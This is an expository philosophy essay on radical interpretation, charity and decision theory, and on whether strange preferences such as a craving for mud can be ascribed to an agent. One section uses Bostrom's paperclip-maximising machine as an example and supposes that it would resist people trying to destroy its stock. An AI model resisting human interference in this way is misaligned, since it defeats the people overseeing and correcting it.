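# Radical interpretation, charity and the ascription of bizarre preferences

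## What it means to ascribe a preference, and why strange ones raise a problem

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what an agent believes, wants and means from facts described without reference to those things, such as how it moves and what surrounds it. W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson and David Lewis gave the task its modern form between 1960 and 1974, largely as a way of asking what makes a belief or a desire the one that it is. Much of the later tradition holds that an interpreter has to find the agent more or less reasonable, a requirement called the principle of charity. If the right interpretation of an agent is one on which it mostly wants sensible things, then some bizarre preferences may be hard, perhaps impossible, to ascribe to anyone, even though they are easy to define mathematically.

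Take a small record of choices. Every cloudy morning for a month, a woman carries an umbrella to work; every clear morning, she leaves it at home. The obvious reading is that she wants to stay dry and believes that the umbrella will help. But another reading turns both halves upside down: she wants to get wet, and she believes that umbrellas draw the rain. (On clear mornings there is no rain to draw, so she spares herself the weight.)

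The second reading does as well as the first by one standard test. In *Affect, desire and interpretation*, Williams (2023) takes an interpretation to assign an agent probabilities (how likely it thinks various things are) and utilities (how much it wants them). The interpretation fits a choice if the chosen option has an expected utility at least as high as any alternative, where expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the first reading gives dryness a utility of 1 and wetness 0, and the woman thinks her chance of staying dry is 0.9 with the umbrella and 0.3 without it. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.9, and leaving it has 0.3. If the second reading gives wetness a utility of 1 and dryness 0, and she thinks her chance of getting wet is 0.9 with the umbrella and 0.3 without it, the two expected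 utilities are the same as before.

Watching her for longer may not settle which reading is right. If she ducks under an awning when it rains, we can keep the second reading by adding one more odd belief, this time about awnings. So what makes it true that she wants to stay dry, if it is true?

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another that guides an agent's choices. A final goal, or basic value, is something the agent wants for its own sake. The woman might want to stay dry for its own sake, but more likely she wants it because she dislikes sitting in damp clothes. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes that represent how strongly the agent prefers them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes utility as a numerical counterpart of desire and points out that, unlike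 degrees of belief, it has no obvious absolute scale.

Coherence is the formal pattern that decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, requires of preferences, whatever they are about. Coherent preferences must be transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and tea to water meets this requirement, and the numbers 3, 2 and 0 can represent his ranking. If he instead prefers water to tea, his ranking runs in a circle, and no numbers can represent it, because the number for tea would have to be larger than itself. The first ranking would be just as coherent if it were of three heaps of gravel instead of three drinks.

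The gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose the man would rather have coffee for certain than toss a fair coin for tea or water. The numbers 3, 2 and 0 fit this preference, because the toss has an expected utility of 1.5 and coffee has 2. Squaring the numbers keeps their order, but they no longer fit, because the toss now has 4.5 and coffee has 4. Adding ten to every number, or doubling them all, would keep the fit. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are as arbitrary as those of a thermometer, so, as Williams argues, choices alone do not fix any fact about whether Ann wants a walk more than Bob does.

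A representation theorem shows that if an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms, including transitivity, then there are probabilities and utilities on which each choice has the highest expected utility available. The best-known version, by the statistician Leonard Savage, starts from a description of what each option would bring about in each circumstance. The two readings of the umbrella disagree about what the woman thinks each option would bring about, so the theorem cannot settle which reading is correct.

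### Is a want there to be found?

Interpretationism is the view that to have certain beliefs and desires is to be correctly interpretable as having them. In a doctoral thesis on the idea's twentieth-century history, Siantonas (2023) explains the reasoning with a neighbour who uses the word "dog". We can investigate what makes it the case that she means dogs by pretending not to know what she means and asking how we would find out. If people interpret one another correctly, the principles they use must have some connection with what meaning is. The interpreter is only a device, since the neighbour can mean dogs without anyone interpreting her. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knew every physical fact, which no real interpreter does.

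Williams applies the view to desires in two steps. First, a person has a desire of a certain strength just when the correct interpretation of her assigns that desire to one of her inner states. Second, the correct interpretation is the one that makes the best rational sense of how she would act, given her evidence. For Williams, the woman wants to stay dry because the best interpretation assigns her that desire, though most people would reverse the order of explanation.

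Many philosophers instead take desires to be inner states that exist whatever an interpreter would make of them. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, describes a common version, in which the mind is a kind of computer and a desire is a sentence-like representation in its "desire box". Timothy Schroeder's theory, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), draws on neuroscience and identifies desires with the brain's machinery for learning from reward. To want something, on this theory, is to use representations of it to drive that learning. If someone's brain used representations of gravel in this way, she would want gravel, and other people's failure to see the point of it would be no evidence that she didn't.

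The two camps are closer than this makes them sound. Anyone who believes in inner representations still has to explain what makes one of them about gravel rather than the smell of wet stone. Chalmers sorts the available explanations by whether they appeal to the information a state carries or to how the system uses that state. He reports that many suspect neither is enough alone, partly because use leaves so much undecided. When use is compatible with two contents, it is tempting to choose the one that makes more sense of the agent, which is again an appeal to charity. According to Elliott, Lewis stands somewhere between the two camps. He thought that beliefs and desires are real inner states, but that people assign contents to them much as they assign numbers to temperatures, to keep track of what the states do.

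### From charity to humanity

The Principle of Charity began as a rule for deciding what a name refers to, which is much narrower than a demand that people be reasonable. The philosopher Neil Wilson proposed it in 1959. In his example, as Siantonas retells it, a man named Charles has used "Caesar" in five sentences: Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, met a violent death on the Ides of March, had a weakness for the ablative absolute (a Latin construction) and was the husband of Boudica. No one fits all five, but one man fits the first four and another fits only the last. Wilson's rule is to choose whoever makes the largest number of Charles's statements true. So "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar, and Charles is wrong that Caesar was Boudica's husband.

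Wilson meant this as an account of what reference consists in. Quine cited Wilson a year later in *Word and Object*, where he imagined a linguist trying to translate a wholly unknown language from its speakers' behaviour. If her draft has them asserting contradictions, Quine advises her to blame the draft, because "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". Quine is judging which of two mistakes is more probable, and Jackman (2003) complains in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* that this turned a theory of meaning into a rule of thumb. Davidson then extended charity to everything that a speaker holds true.

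Richard Grandy thought that we should interpret people by analogy with ourselves, ascribing the attitudes that would make sense for someone who had lived their life, rather than trying to make what they say true. He called this the principle of humanity. In his example from *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973), Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a ..." The martini drinker in front of Paul is not a philosopher, but a man with a martini in the garden, where Paul cannot see him, is. An interpreter who wants Paul to speak the truth should take him to mean the man in the garden, which is absurd. Anyone in Paul's place might be wrong about the man in front of them, but would have no view about the man in the garden.

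The example rests on Grandy's view that people translate one another mainly to predict one another, and that the best model anyone has for this is their own mind. A translation that connects someone's beliefs and desires in a way too bizarre to follow is therefore useless for prediction. Siantonas illustrates this with a bridegroom who, on some translation, wants to dance with an abacus and believes that doing so will halve the number of shots Leeds United take at goal. An interpreter could not predict what he would do next.

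The two principles diverge further when someone has been mistaken about something all her life. Consider a girl whose village has always told her that the nearest well is poisonous. Its water is good, but she walks two miles to another well. An interpreter who tries to interpret her beliefs as true has to find something true that she could mean by "poisonous", perhaps that the well belongs to a rival family. Under the principle of humanity, the interpreter can ascribe the false belief to her, since anyone with her upbringing would hold it. That belief also explains her aversion to good water, which would otherwise look perverse.

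Grandy's case is strong against anyone who only counts true sentences, but it is not clear that his main targets did so. Siantonas doubts that Quine was ever trying to maximise truth. Davidson, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, let an interpreter ascribe beliefs she thinks false when the speaker's history makes that more reasonable, which is most of what Grandy wanted. Jackman defends Wilson on other grounds, arguing that the original principle was about what words refer to once it is settled which sentences a person accepts, and was never a method for deciding what attitudes to ascribe. That may rescue Wilson, but a rule about what words refer to does not help an interpreter decide which wants to ascribe.

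To cover wants, charity needs a broader form, in which we interpret an agent as mostly believing *and wanting* what it should. Williams defends a version of this. He says that he slightly prefers granary bread to white, and that he would be unreasonable if the gap between those two desires were as wide as the gap between wanting to sit in a warm room and wanting to be tortured to death. An interpretation that made the gap that wide would therefore be worse, even if it fitted every choice he made. This constraint is substantive because it limits what an agent may want and how much, whereas coherence limits only how its wants fit together.

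The umbrella example shows why the broader form matters. The reading on which the woman wants to get wet, and thinks her umbrella won't keep her dry, is easy to dismiss on either principle. She has stayed dry under umbrellas before, and nothing in her life would explain her thinking otherwise. On a third reading, all her beliefs are sensible and she simply wants, for its own sake, to have her umbrella underneath a cloud. Her evidence does not count against that reading. If it is wrong, that is because this is a poor thing to want, or at least something that nothing in her history would lead a person to want.

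### A presumption or a ban

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The standard example is a very intelligent machine that wants only to make paperclips. Its preferences are formally coherent: if utility is the number of paperclips in existence, they are transitive. But if ascribing a preference requires finding the agent reasonable, it is unclear whether anything can be said to want only paperclips. A determined interpreter could say that the machine wants people to be happy and believes that paperclips make them so. This reading replaces a bizarre desire with a bizarre belief, so anyone who requires both desires and beliefs to be reasonable will have to weigh one against the other.

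Much depends on how strong the demand is. It might be a ban, so that no correct interpretation includes a want of the forbidden kind, however well it fits the evidence. Or it might be a defeasible presumption, so that strangeness counts against an interpretation but enough evidence can outweigh it.

The literature mostly supports the presumption. Quine would let a translator credit a whole people with the belief that rabbits are men reincarnate if avoiding it would make the rest of the translation much more complicated. Elliott finds in Lewis a "defeasible presumption of rationality", and insists that Lewis required only near-enough rationality, with plenty of room for error. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis treated the suitability of a meaning as a matter of degree. He was discussing what words refer to, and his example was "grue", an artificial predicate that covers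 some green things and some blue ones. He considered an interpretation that uses grue worse, to that extent, than one that uses blue, but he did not rule it out.

Williams distinguishes a weaker and a stronger form of the presumption. In the weaker form, reasonable wants only break ties between interpretations that do equally well on structural grounds such as fit and coherence. In the stronger form, an interpreter may give up a little structure for a large gain in reasonableness. Suppose the woman took her umbrella on each of her last 100 cloudy mornings, including three when she trusted a forecast of no rain. Wanting to stay dry accounts for 97 of those mornings, and wanting her umbrella under a cloud accounts for all 100. Under the weaker form, the interpreter ascribes the strange want, because the two interpretations are not tied. Under the stronger form, the interpreter probably ascribes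 the ordinary want and attributes the other three mornings to habit. A ban on strange wants would require the ordinary want even if it accounted for only 60 mornings. If no permissible want accounted for her behaviour, an interpreter under the ban could conclude only that she had no wants in the matter.

Grandy comes closest to ruling out strange preferences, since he would reject a translation that is too bizarre. But his reason was that such a translation is useless for prediction, which hardly applies to the paperclip machine. Nothing followed from the abacus, but a desire for paperclips lets us predict that the machine will buy wire, guard its factories and resist anyone who tries to melt down the stock. Its beliefs and desires connect in the ordinary way, and only its final goal is odd.

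## A speaker known only by behaviour

Donald Davidson and David Lewis each described how an interpreter could work out what a person believes, what she wants and what her words mean, starting with no knowledge of any of the three. Davidson's first attempt, *Radical Interpretation* (1973), dealt only with beliefs and meanings. Suppose a stranger says "Es regnet", and the interpreter can tell that she holds the sentence true but not what it means. She holds it true because of both what she believes about the weather and what she means by the words. The interpreter could work out either one from the other, but he knows neither.

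Davidson used charity to break into this circle, as Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017) explains. The interpreter assumes that most of the stranger's beliefs are true and looks for meanings that would make them so. If she holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby, and not otherwise, the sentence probably means that it is raining. The interpreter's goal is a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence of her language is true.

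Davidson brought in desires in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* (1980) and again in "Expressing Evaluations" (1984, collected in *Problems of Rationality*, 2004). By the second essay he thought desire was in one way more basic than belief, because someone who knows enough about a person's desires can work out what she believes, but not the reverse.

His example is a climber who wants to see into the next valley. An easy mountain may or may not give her the view, and a hard one certainly will. She would most like to climb the easy mountain and see the valley, and least like to climb it and see nothing. She ranks the hard climb halfway between the two. If we give these outcomes utilities of 1, 0 and 0.5, the expected utility of the easy mountain is her probability of getting the view from it. So if she chooses the easy mountain, she must think that probability is at least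 a half.

### From preferences to meanings

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had shown how to measure a person's beliefs and desires from their preferences among gambles like this one. But Davidson thought that an interpreter could not tell whether a stranger had understood a gamble, with its link between climbing and seeing, unless they could already talk to each other. He turned instead to a theory by Richard Jeffrey, with a representation theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, that needs only preferences about which propositions are true. Davidson replaced the propositions with the speaker's own sentences. The interpreter can then record that the speaker would rather one sentence were true than another, without understanding either sentence.

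It is not obvious how the interpreter would find out which sentences a speaker prefers to be true. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* (2021), a speaker who picks one of two sentences might be picking the one she wants to be true or the one she thinks is true. They set this difficulty aside, and so did Davidson.

In Jeffrey's theory, the utility of a sentence is roughly how welcome the news of its truth would be. Davidson compares it to the price we would pay to be certain of it. He would greatly dislike being struck by a meteor, but he would get little satisfaction from learning that none will strike him before he finishes his paragraph, because he is already practically sure of it. A tautology, such as "it will snow tomorrow or it won't", is no news, so its utility is zero.

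The utility of any other sentence is an average over the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Since a sentence S and its negation cover every possibility between them, their weighted average must be the utility of a tautology:

(probability of S × utility of S) + (probability of not-S × utility of not-S) = 0

Suppose the interpreter finds two sentences, A and B, that the speaker would be equally glad to find true, and gives each a utility of 1. The speaker would hate A to be false, so not-A has a utility of −99. She would hardly mind if B were false, so not-B has a utility of −1/99. By the equation, she must give A a probability of 0.99 and B a probability of 0.01.

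Even without the numbers, the interpreter could have worked out which sentence she thinks more probable. If two sentences would be equally good news to her, she thinks the one whose falsity would be worse news is more probable. In Davidson's example, A means "There is no nuclear war tomorrow" and B means "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow", but the interpreter does not yet know what either sentence means.

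All this assumes that the interpreter can recognise negations and tautologies in a language he doesn't understand. Davidson shows how he could find both by identifying a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both" and can be used to define "and", "or" and "not". Say the speaker joins sentences with the word "nuk". If "nuk" is the Sheffer stroke, then "S nuk S" means "not both S and S", which is the negation of S. And "T nuk (T nuk T)" means "not both T and not-T", which is a tautology.

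The interpreter can check this against her preferences. She should be indifferent between "S nuk T" and "T nuk S". If S is better news than the supposed tautology, "T nuk (T nuk T)", then "S nuk S" should be worse news than it, and if S is worse, "S nuk S" should be better. (The essay's formula for this second test contains a slip, but Davidson's intention is clear from his explanation that nobody can prefer both a sentence and its negation to a tautology.) If "nuk" meant "and", the second test would fail. "S nuk S" would mean S and "T nuk (T nuk T)" would mean T, so whenever she preferred S to T, she would also prefer "S nuk S" to T.

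Once the interpreter has identified the logical words, he sorts the speaker's other words into names, predicates and so on, using the inferences she reliably makes. Then he looks at what is going on around her. She may give a sentence a probability close to 1 when she stands in a downpour, a lower one when she peers at drizzle through a dirty window, and one close to 0 under a clear sky. He guesses that the sentence means that it is raining. If she treats another sentence, which he has tentatively translated as "there is a patter on the roof", as evidence for the first, both guesses gain support.

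Davidson wanted to show that the pattern in a person's attitudes is rich enough for an interpreter to work out their contents. He did not think anyone really learns a language this way. The method already relies on charity, because the guess about rain is sensible only if the speaker is usually right about the weather.

### How far values may differ

The speaker could satisfy all of Jeffrey's axioms while wanting nothing but broken crockery. But near the end of "Expressing Evaluations", Davidson extends charity from beliefs to values: "I must also match up your values with mine". His reason is that the objects of a person's beliefs and values are also their causes. To find out what the speaker is thinking about or wanting, the interpreter has to find something in the world that affects them both, and assume that she thinks and wants roughly what he does in response to it.

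Davidson does not say how much agreement this requires, except that there must be enough "to give point to our differences". People can disagree about the value of almost anything, provided they agree on enough else to make clear what they disagree about. He insists that finding this common ground is a condition of understanding someone.

In a later essay, "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values" (1986), he considered what to do when the translation that best matches the speaker's beliefs to the interpreter's makes their desires differ. According to a passage quoted by Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, the interpreter may have to translate a sentence that the speaker believes and welcomes by one that he himself believes and hates. Suppose a speaker holds a certain sentence true only on frosty mornings and cheers up whenever she utters it. An interpreter who loathes frost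 should still take her to mean that there is frost, and to be pleased about it, if every other translation would cause more problems elsewhere.

Charity about any single want is a presumption that other evidence can outweigh. Davidson is much stricter about a mind as a whole. He says that if we could not even in principle understand a creature in terms of our own beliefs, values and way of communicating, it is "a creature without what we mean by 'thoughts'". On this view, a person can have one very strange want, but perhaps not only very strange wants.

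The argument for assuming that a speaker's desires resemble ours is weaker than the corresponding argument about beliefs, as Ludwig points out. Beliefs about rain usually come and go with the rain, so an interpreter who can see the weather has a good clue to them. Desires don't track their objects in this way, because their function is to get the world to match them. A farmer may want rain through three months of drought and stop wanting it when it comes. We have to work out what she wants indirectly, by asking which desires would make her actions sensible given her beliefs, and this procedure doesn't require her desires to resemble ours.

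Ludwig adds the case of a group of sociopaths who retire to an island and raise children who are sociopaths too. After some generations the islanders have lost most of our moral vocabulary, because they have no use for it. Ludwig thinks visitors would have no great difficulty interpreting them. That seems right, but the islanders still share our norms of prudence and of reasoning from evidence, so they presumably store food and keep away from cliffs. The case shows that an interpreter can do without shared morality, but not that he could make sense of people who were also indifferent to hunger, pain and their own deaths.

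Ludwig's objection is part of a dispute about what Davidson took a desire to be. On a Humean view, desires are states that move us to act, and to call something good is only to express a desire for it. Robert Myers, in a 2016 book with Claudine Verheggen, argued that Davidson rejected this view. One of his examples is a chess player who could improve his chances by unnerving his opponent but has no inclination to, because he sees no reason to win that way.

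Ludwig replies that a Humean who uses decision theory can explain the chess player, and that Davidson was a Humean of this sophisticated kind. The player's desire to improve his skill might have a weight of 10 and his desire to win a weight of 2. If he plays fair, he has a 0.8 chance of improving and a 0.5 chance of winning, so the expected utility is 9. If he unnerves his opponent, the chances are 0.1 and 0.9, so the expected utility is 2.8. We can therefore explain why he plays fair without appealing to any judgement about reasons that is separate from his desires.

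But on these figures the extra chance of winning still counts in favour of unnerving the opponent. Myers (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Paul Hurley*, thinks a player may see nothing in favour of a win that does not serve his reasons for playing. The Humean could say the player values winning only for the sake of skill. Myers expects the same problem with the desire for skill, since there will be ways of acquiring it that the player sees no reason to take. In his view, a person's desires, taken as a system, aim to be right about what there is reason to do.

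Hurley (2020), in *Davidson's Debt to Anscombe*, agrees with Myers that Davidson was not a Humean, but thinks the connection with value is present in each separate desire. To want something sweet is partly to judge that eating something sweet would be desirable and partly to be disposed to eat it. Because the judgement can be false, good evidence against it can remove the desire.

Davidson's texts do not settle the matter. Hurley and Ludwig both quote the line in his essay "Intending" (1978) which says that value judgements can express all such attitudes. Ludwig takes it to mean that the judgement is nothing over and above the desire, and Hurley takes it to mean that the desire already contains the judgement. Myers concedes that Davidson sometimes wrote as though he were still a Humean.

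If Myers or Hurley is right, charity about beliefs might extend to desires through beliefs about what is good. Ludwig doubts that this is enough. People could have a concept of the good that guided their actions just as ours does, but apply it to quite different things. An interpreter could recognise the concept by its role and still disagree with them about what is good. So all three readings need a further argument to get from shared beliefs about rain to shared values.

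### Karl

Lewis's 1974 paper, also called *Radical Interpretation*, was partly a reply to Davidson. In Elliott's summary, the interpreter has to work out from the physical facts what an ordinary man called Karl believes and wants. Lewis gives two main principles for doing so.

The Rationalisation Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to provide good reasons for his behaviour. If his arm goes up, we should ascribe to him beliefs and desires that give raising it at least as high an expected utility as anything else he could have done. Lewis suggests that the Principle of Charity requires Karl to share our inductive method and our system of basic values. The shared method would produce roughly our beliefs from our evidence and roughly Karl's beliefs from his. The shared values would produce roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with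 his.

Suppose Karl throws away a plate of fresh oysters. If oysters once made him ill, he can share both the method and the values of someone who would have eaten them, since neither wants to be ill and both have learnt from experience. But if he wants, for its own sake, that oysters should lie in dustbins, his history does not help explain the difference between them, because few of us have basic values that would produce that desire in anyone, whatever he believed.

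Lewis therefore differs from Davidson on where Karl should agree with us. Karl's everyday wants can differ from ours as much as his life gives him reason to, which is close to Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, but his basic values should be about the same as ours. Even this requirement can be relaxed, because if no interpretation satisfies both principles perfectly, the correct one is the best compromise between them. If several tie for best, there is no fact about which is right.

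### Can decision theory carry the weight?

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that neither method can work if it relies on any existing decision theory. They rename Karl Karla, and assume that there is a fact about what she believes and wants. The physical facts and the principles of interpretation must then determine what those beliefs and desires are, leaving vague only what is vague in Karla's own mind. The interpreter cannot start with facts about her mind, because those are what he is trying to explain. They argue that every available theory either leaves her beliefs and desires underdetermined, does not apply to ordinary people, or requires information that the interpreter cannot have.

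Jeffrey's theory underdetermines the answer. Suppose Karla would rather it didn't rain tomorrow. Here are two interpretations of her:

| | Probability of rain | Utility of rain | Probability of no rain | Utility of no rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | −2 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Second | 0.4 | −3 | 0.6 | 2 |

Both interpretations satisfy the equation for a sentence and its negation, and both rank a dry day above no news and no news above rain. We can extend the second interpretation to everything else she cares about by multiplying each sentence's probability in the first by one plus a sixth of its utility, and dividing its utility by the same number. The second interpretation then ranks all her sentences in the same order as the first, provided the first gave no sentence a utility of −6 or lower. The product of probability and utility stays the same (it is −1.2 for rain in both rows). Hattiangadi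 and Stefánsson argue that Karla's preferences fix this product but not the two numbers that go into it.

This is awkward for Davidson, because his interpreter needs to know which sentences Karla holds true before he can look for meanings that make them true. If she holds a sentence true when she thinks it more than 50 per cent likely, then on the first interpretation she holds it true that it will rain, and on the second that it won't. An interpreter who wants her to be right could therefore translate her words differently depending on which interpretation he adopts.

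The problem is real, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson overstate how far it extends. They claim that, apart from special cases, Jeffrey's theory cannot settle which of two logically independent propositions Karla thinks more probable. Their two example propositions are that she will have a successful career and it will snow in London, and that she will have a successful career and it will snow in Copenhagen. If she doesn't care where it snows, these are equally good news, and the interpreter can use the same test as for the nuclear war and the quarter. She thinks the more probable proposition is the one she would be sorrier to find false. The ambiguity arises when the propositions differ in utility, as rain and no rain do.

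It would disappear altogether if there were no limit to how good or bad things could be for Karla. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's preferences are unlimited, and it would be odd if someone had to have unlimited preferences to have any beliefs.

Leonard Savage's theory gives a unique set of probabilities, but it relies on an assumption that keeps it from applying to ordinary people. The theory assumes that, for every outcome, Karla has preferences about an act that would produce that outcome whatever else happened. One such act would give humanity another 200,000 years even if a meteorite had just killed everyone. Nobody could perform this act, and a sensible person would know that. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu later reduced the number of these constant acts to two, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that even two are too many.

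Other theories rely on information that the interpreter doesn't have. James Joyce adds facts about which of two propositions Karla finds more probable. These remove the ambiguity, but they are facts about her mind. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, Karla might prefer to learn that if dinner is chicken there will be white wine than to learn that if it is beef there will be beer. An interpreter can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer and see which she takes, but no choice he could offer would show which conditional she prefers. He also can't use the Sheffer stroke to find her word for "if", because Bradley's conditionals are not truth-functional, meaning that the truth or falsity of their parts doesn't settle whether they are true.

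Elliott replies on Lewis's behalf that Lewis never tried to derive beliefs and desires from preferences alone. Representation theorems assume much more than the decision theories they are about, and Lewis only wanted people to be roughly rational, so he had no reason to require Karl to satisfy any theorem's axioms. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also say that Lewis hoped to read preferences off "raw behaviour". Elliott thinks they misread the passage, which is about whether to describe behaviour in physical or mental terms.

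He also argues that we shouldn't expect to read preferences so directly off choices. Karl is cycling along a path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in the same lane. His first choice is to change lanes, his second is to keep going and let the other cyclist move, and his third is to stop. We can't confirm that he prefers keeping going to stopping just by seeing what he does when he can't change lanes. If he finds that he can't, he may conclude that the other cyclist can't either, and stop. Losing the option has given him new evidence, which has changed his preferences.

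Elliott's Lewis therefore considers how Karl would respond to all sorts of evidence, whether his attitudes would be reasonable for someone with his history, and also how the same inner states work in other members of his kind. At least within Jeffrey's theory, responses to evidence will not separate the two interpretations of Karla. What she prefers after learning something depends on how she already ranked the possibilities in which it is true, and the two interpretations rank all of these alike. But they can differ in how reasonable they make her attitudes. If she has just read a forecast that gives rain a 60 per cent chance, and has always found such forecasts reliable, the first interpretation makes more sense of her.

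Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipate this move. They say the interpreter must know what Karla took her evidence to be and what she thought before she had it in order to decide what it is reasonable for her to believe, and these are more facts about her mind. Elliott answers that the interpreter does not have to know these facts first. A state is an experience of something round partly because round things normally cause it, and partly because it leads to the beliefs and behaviour we would expect of someone who had seen something round. The interpreter works out experiences, beliefs, desires and options together, and chooses the combination that makes the best sense overall.

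Davidson might say something similar. He thought that the contents of beliefs, desires and sentences emerge together at the end of interpretation, so he could use charity to help choose the probabilities as well as the meanings. He was also more willing than Lewis to accept that some questions about a speaker have no answer. According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, he compared the choice between rival interpretations to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. That comparison works for the unit of a utility scale, but it is harder to accept when Karla expects rain on one interpretation and a dry day on the other.

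Elliott's reply answers the charge of circularity better than the charge of underdetermination. Lewis conjectured that only one interpretation could satisfy his principles perfectly, but he offered no proof, and Elliott grants that Lewis only sketched the principles. The reply also relies more on charity. If coherent preferences leave it open whether Karla expects rain, an interpreter needs a view of what it is reasonable to believe and want even in ordinary cases. Lewis said little more about wants than that there are presumptive limits on what we can desire for its own sake, and that a basic craving for a saucer of mud, an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, lies outside them.

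## A craving for a saucer of mud

Anscombe brought up the saucer of mud in section 37 of *Intention* (1957), a book about what it is to act for a reason. She was arguing against the view that a person can want anything at all. She suggested that anyone who holds this view should go up to someone and say that he wants a saucer of mud, or a twig of mountain ash. The other person will probably ask what for, and he should reply that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it.

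Anscombe thinks most listeners would guess that this was a philosopher's example and drop the matter. But a listener who took the request seriously would try to find out what the speaker saw in mud. Perhaps it is a symbol of something, or he finds it delightful, or he wants something to call his own. If the speaker rejects all these suggestions on the grounds that anything can be an object of desire and he simply happens to desire this, Anscombe thinks he is talking nonsense.

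She also asks what he would do if he got what he asked for. Suppose he says he wants a pin, and someone gives him one. He smiles, says his want is gratified, puts the pin down and forgets about it. We have no more reason to think he wanted a pin than to think he wanted to see whether anyone would fetch him one. But if a man collects certain objects, keeps them near him and fights off anyone who tries to take them, Anscombe agrees that he evidently wants to own them, though he may be an idiot.

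The pin example shows only that saying "I want it" is not enough to count as wanting it, which everyone can accept. The mud example is meant to show the more controversial claim that a person who wants a thing must see something good in it.

### Where "what for?" stops

Anscombe calls the answer that the listener is looking for a desirability characterisation, meaning a description of the thing under which it looks good to the person who wants it. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, explains the idea with a farmer going to market. We ask why he is going, and he says he wants to buy a Jersey cow. We ask why he wants one, and he says that a farm like his could do with one. It would be absurd to then ask why he wants something he could do with. Until he reaches such a description, we can still sensibly ask what is good about the thing he wants, so Anscombe concludes that his reasoning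 must start from one.

Anscombe's claim covers only people who act for a reason. She accepts that people do some things for no particular reason, and Gosling's example is sticking out one's tongue at one's hostess. A man who scoops up some mud on a whim is therefore not a counterexample. To be one, he would have to set out to get mud, say by driving to the river with a saucer.

How much the claim rules out depends on what counts as seeing something good. In one passage Anscombe requires only that a man "should see what he wants under the aspect of some good", and there are many kinds of good. Even Milton's Satan, who says "Evil be thou my good", can meet this requirement if he thinks that choosing evil keeps his will free. This makes Satan rather tame. Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good*, complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally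 unless he regards it or its consequences as desirable. As Hurley points out, Anscombe compares the link between wanting and good to the link between judgement and truth. People can want things that are bad, just as they can judge false things to be true.

But later in *On Desiring the Desirable*, E. J. Bond points out a stronger requirement. The person may be wrong that the thing has the good he sees in it, but that good "must really be one of the many forms of good". A man who wants mud because he thinks it will cure his rheumatism meets this requirement even if mud does nothing for rheumatism, because health is a good, but a man who says that mud is good because it is brown and wet does not meet it.

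The stronger requirement limits what people can want for its own sake, so we need some way to tell which descriptions are on the list of goods. Gosling shows that we can't do this by checking whether it would be absurd to ask "what for?" once someone has given the description. He imagines a man who loves his food and becomes convinced that only healthy food is enjoyable. The man asks for a nut cutlet and, when we ask why, says that it is healthy. If we stopped there, we would take him for a hypochondriac, when all he is after is pleasure. We could require him to want the cutlet *just* because it is healthy, and then it would be odd to ask him what for. But it would be equally odd to ask this of someone who wanted a thing just because it was an apple, or just because it was mud, since the word "just" already rules out any further purpose.

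Gosling's other example is a tourist who searches a small town for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. If we ask what he wants breakfast for, he may not know what to say. He will agree that breakfast is pleasant and keeps him going through the morning, but he hadn't thought of either, so neither was his reason. Anscombe could put breakfast itself on the list, but then she would have to add lunch and tea. Or she could say that his reasoning is somehow defective. Gosling has some sympathy with this reply, though he finds it hard to say what the defect is. He suggests that health and pleasure may be like breakfast, in that nobody finds it odd to want them because so many people do.

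If he is right, a craving for mud is puzzling only because it is rare. But rarity can't be the full explanation, because some very unusual aims are easy to understand. Hardly anyone sets out to hear every cathedral organ in Europe, but we would not be baffled by someone who did. Still, Gosling's tourist makes plans and acts on them without seeing his goal as good in any respect, so it is hard to insist that everyone who acts for a reason must see some good in their goal.

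### People who eat earth

People in many parts of the world eat earth, usually clay, and some crave it, especially during pregnancy. Shops in parts of West Africa and the American South sell it for eating. Clay-eaters don't usually say that they just want it. They may praise its smell, which resembles the smell of the ground after rain, or say that it settles the stomach. So although they seem at first to refute Anscombe, a defender could say that this is what she would expect, because we understand the craving once we know what the clay-eater likes about clay.

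This defence concedes a lot. Everyone counts pleasure as a good, and we can't say in advance what someone will find pleasant. If a craving for mud makes sense as soon as the person likes the taste, then Anscombe's requirement restricts how people want things but hardly limits what they can want.

It is also unclear whether the liking comes before the craving. Smithies and Weiss suggest in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action* that when we want something for no further reason, it may seem good to us because we want it, in which case its seeming good was not our reason for wanting it. Cravings for earth often accompany a shortage of iron, and they can fade when the person takes iron tablets. Imagine a woman with such a craving, who now finds the smell of clay wonderful, though a year ago it would have disgusted her. She doesn't know that she is short of iron, so she doesn't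 want clay for the sake of iron, and the shortage is not a desirability characterisation. But once we hear about the shortage, her craving no longer puzzles us, even if she tells us that she can see nothing good about clay and wishes the craving would go away.

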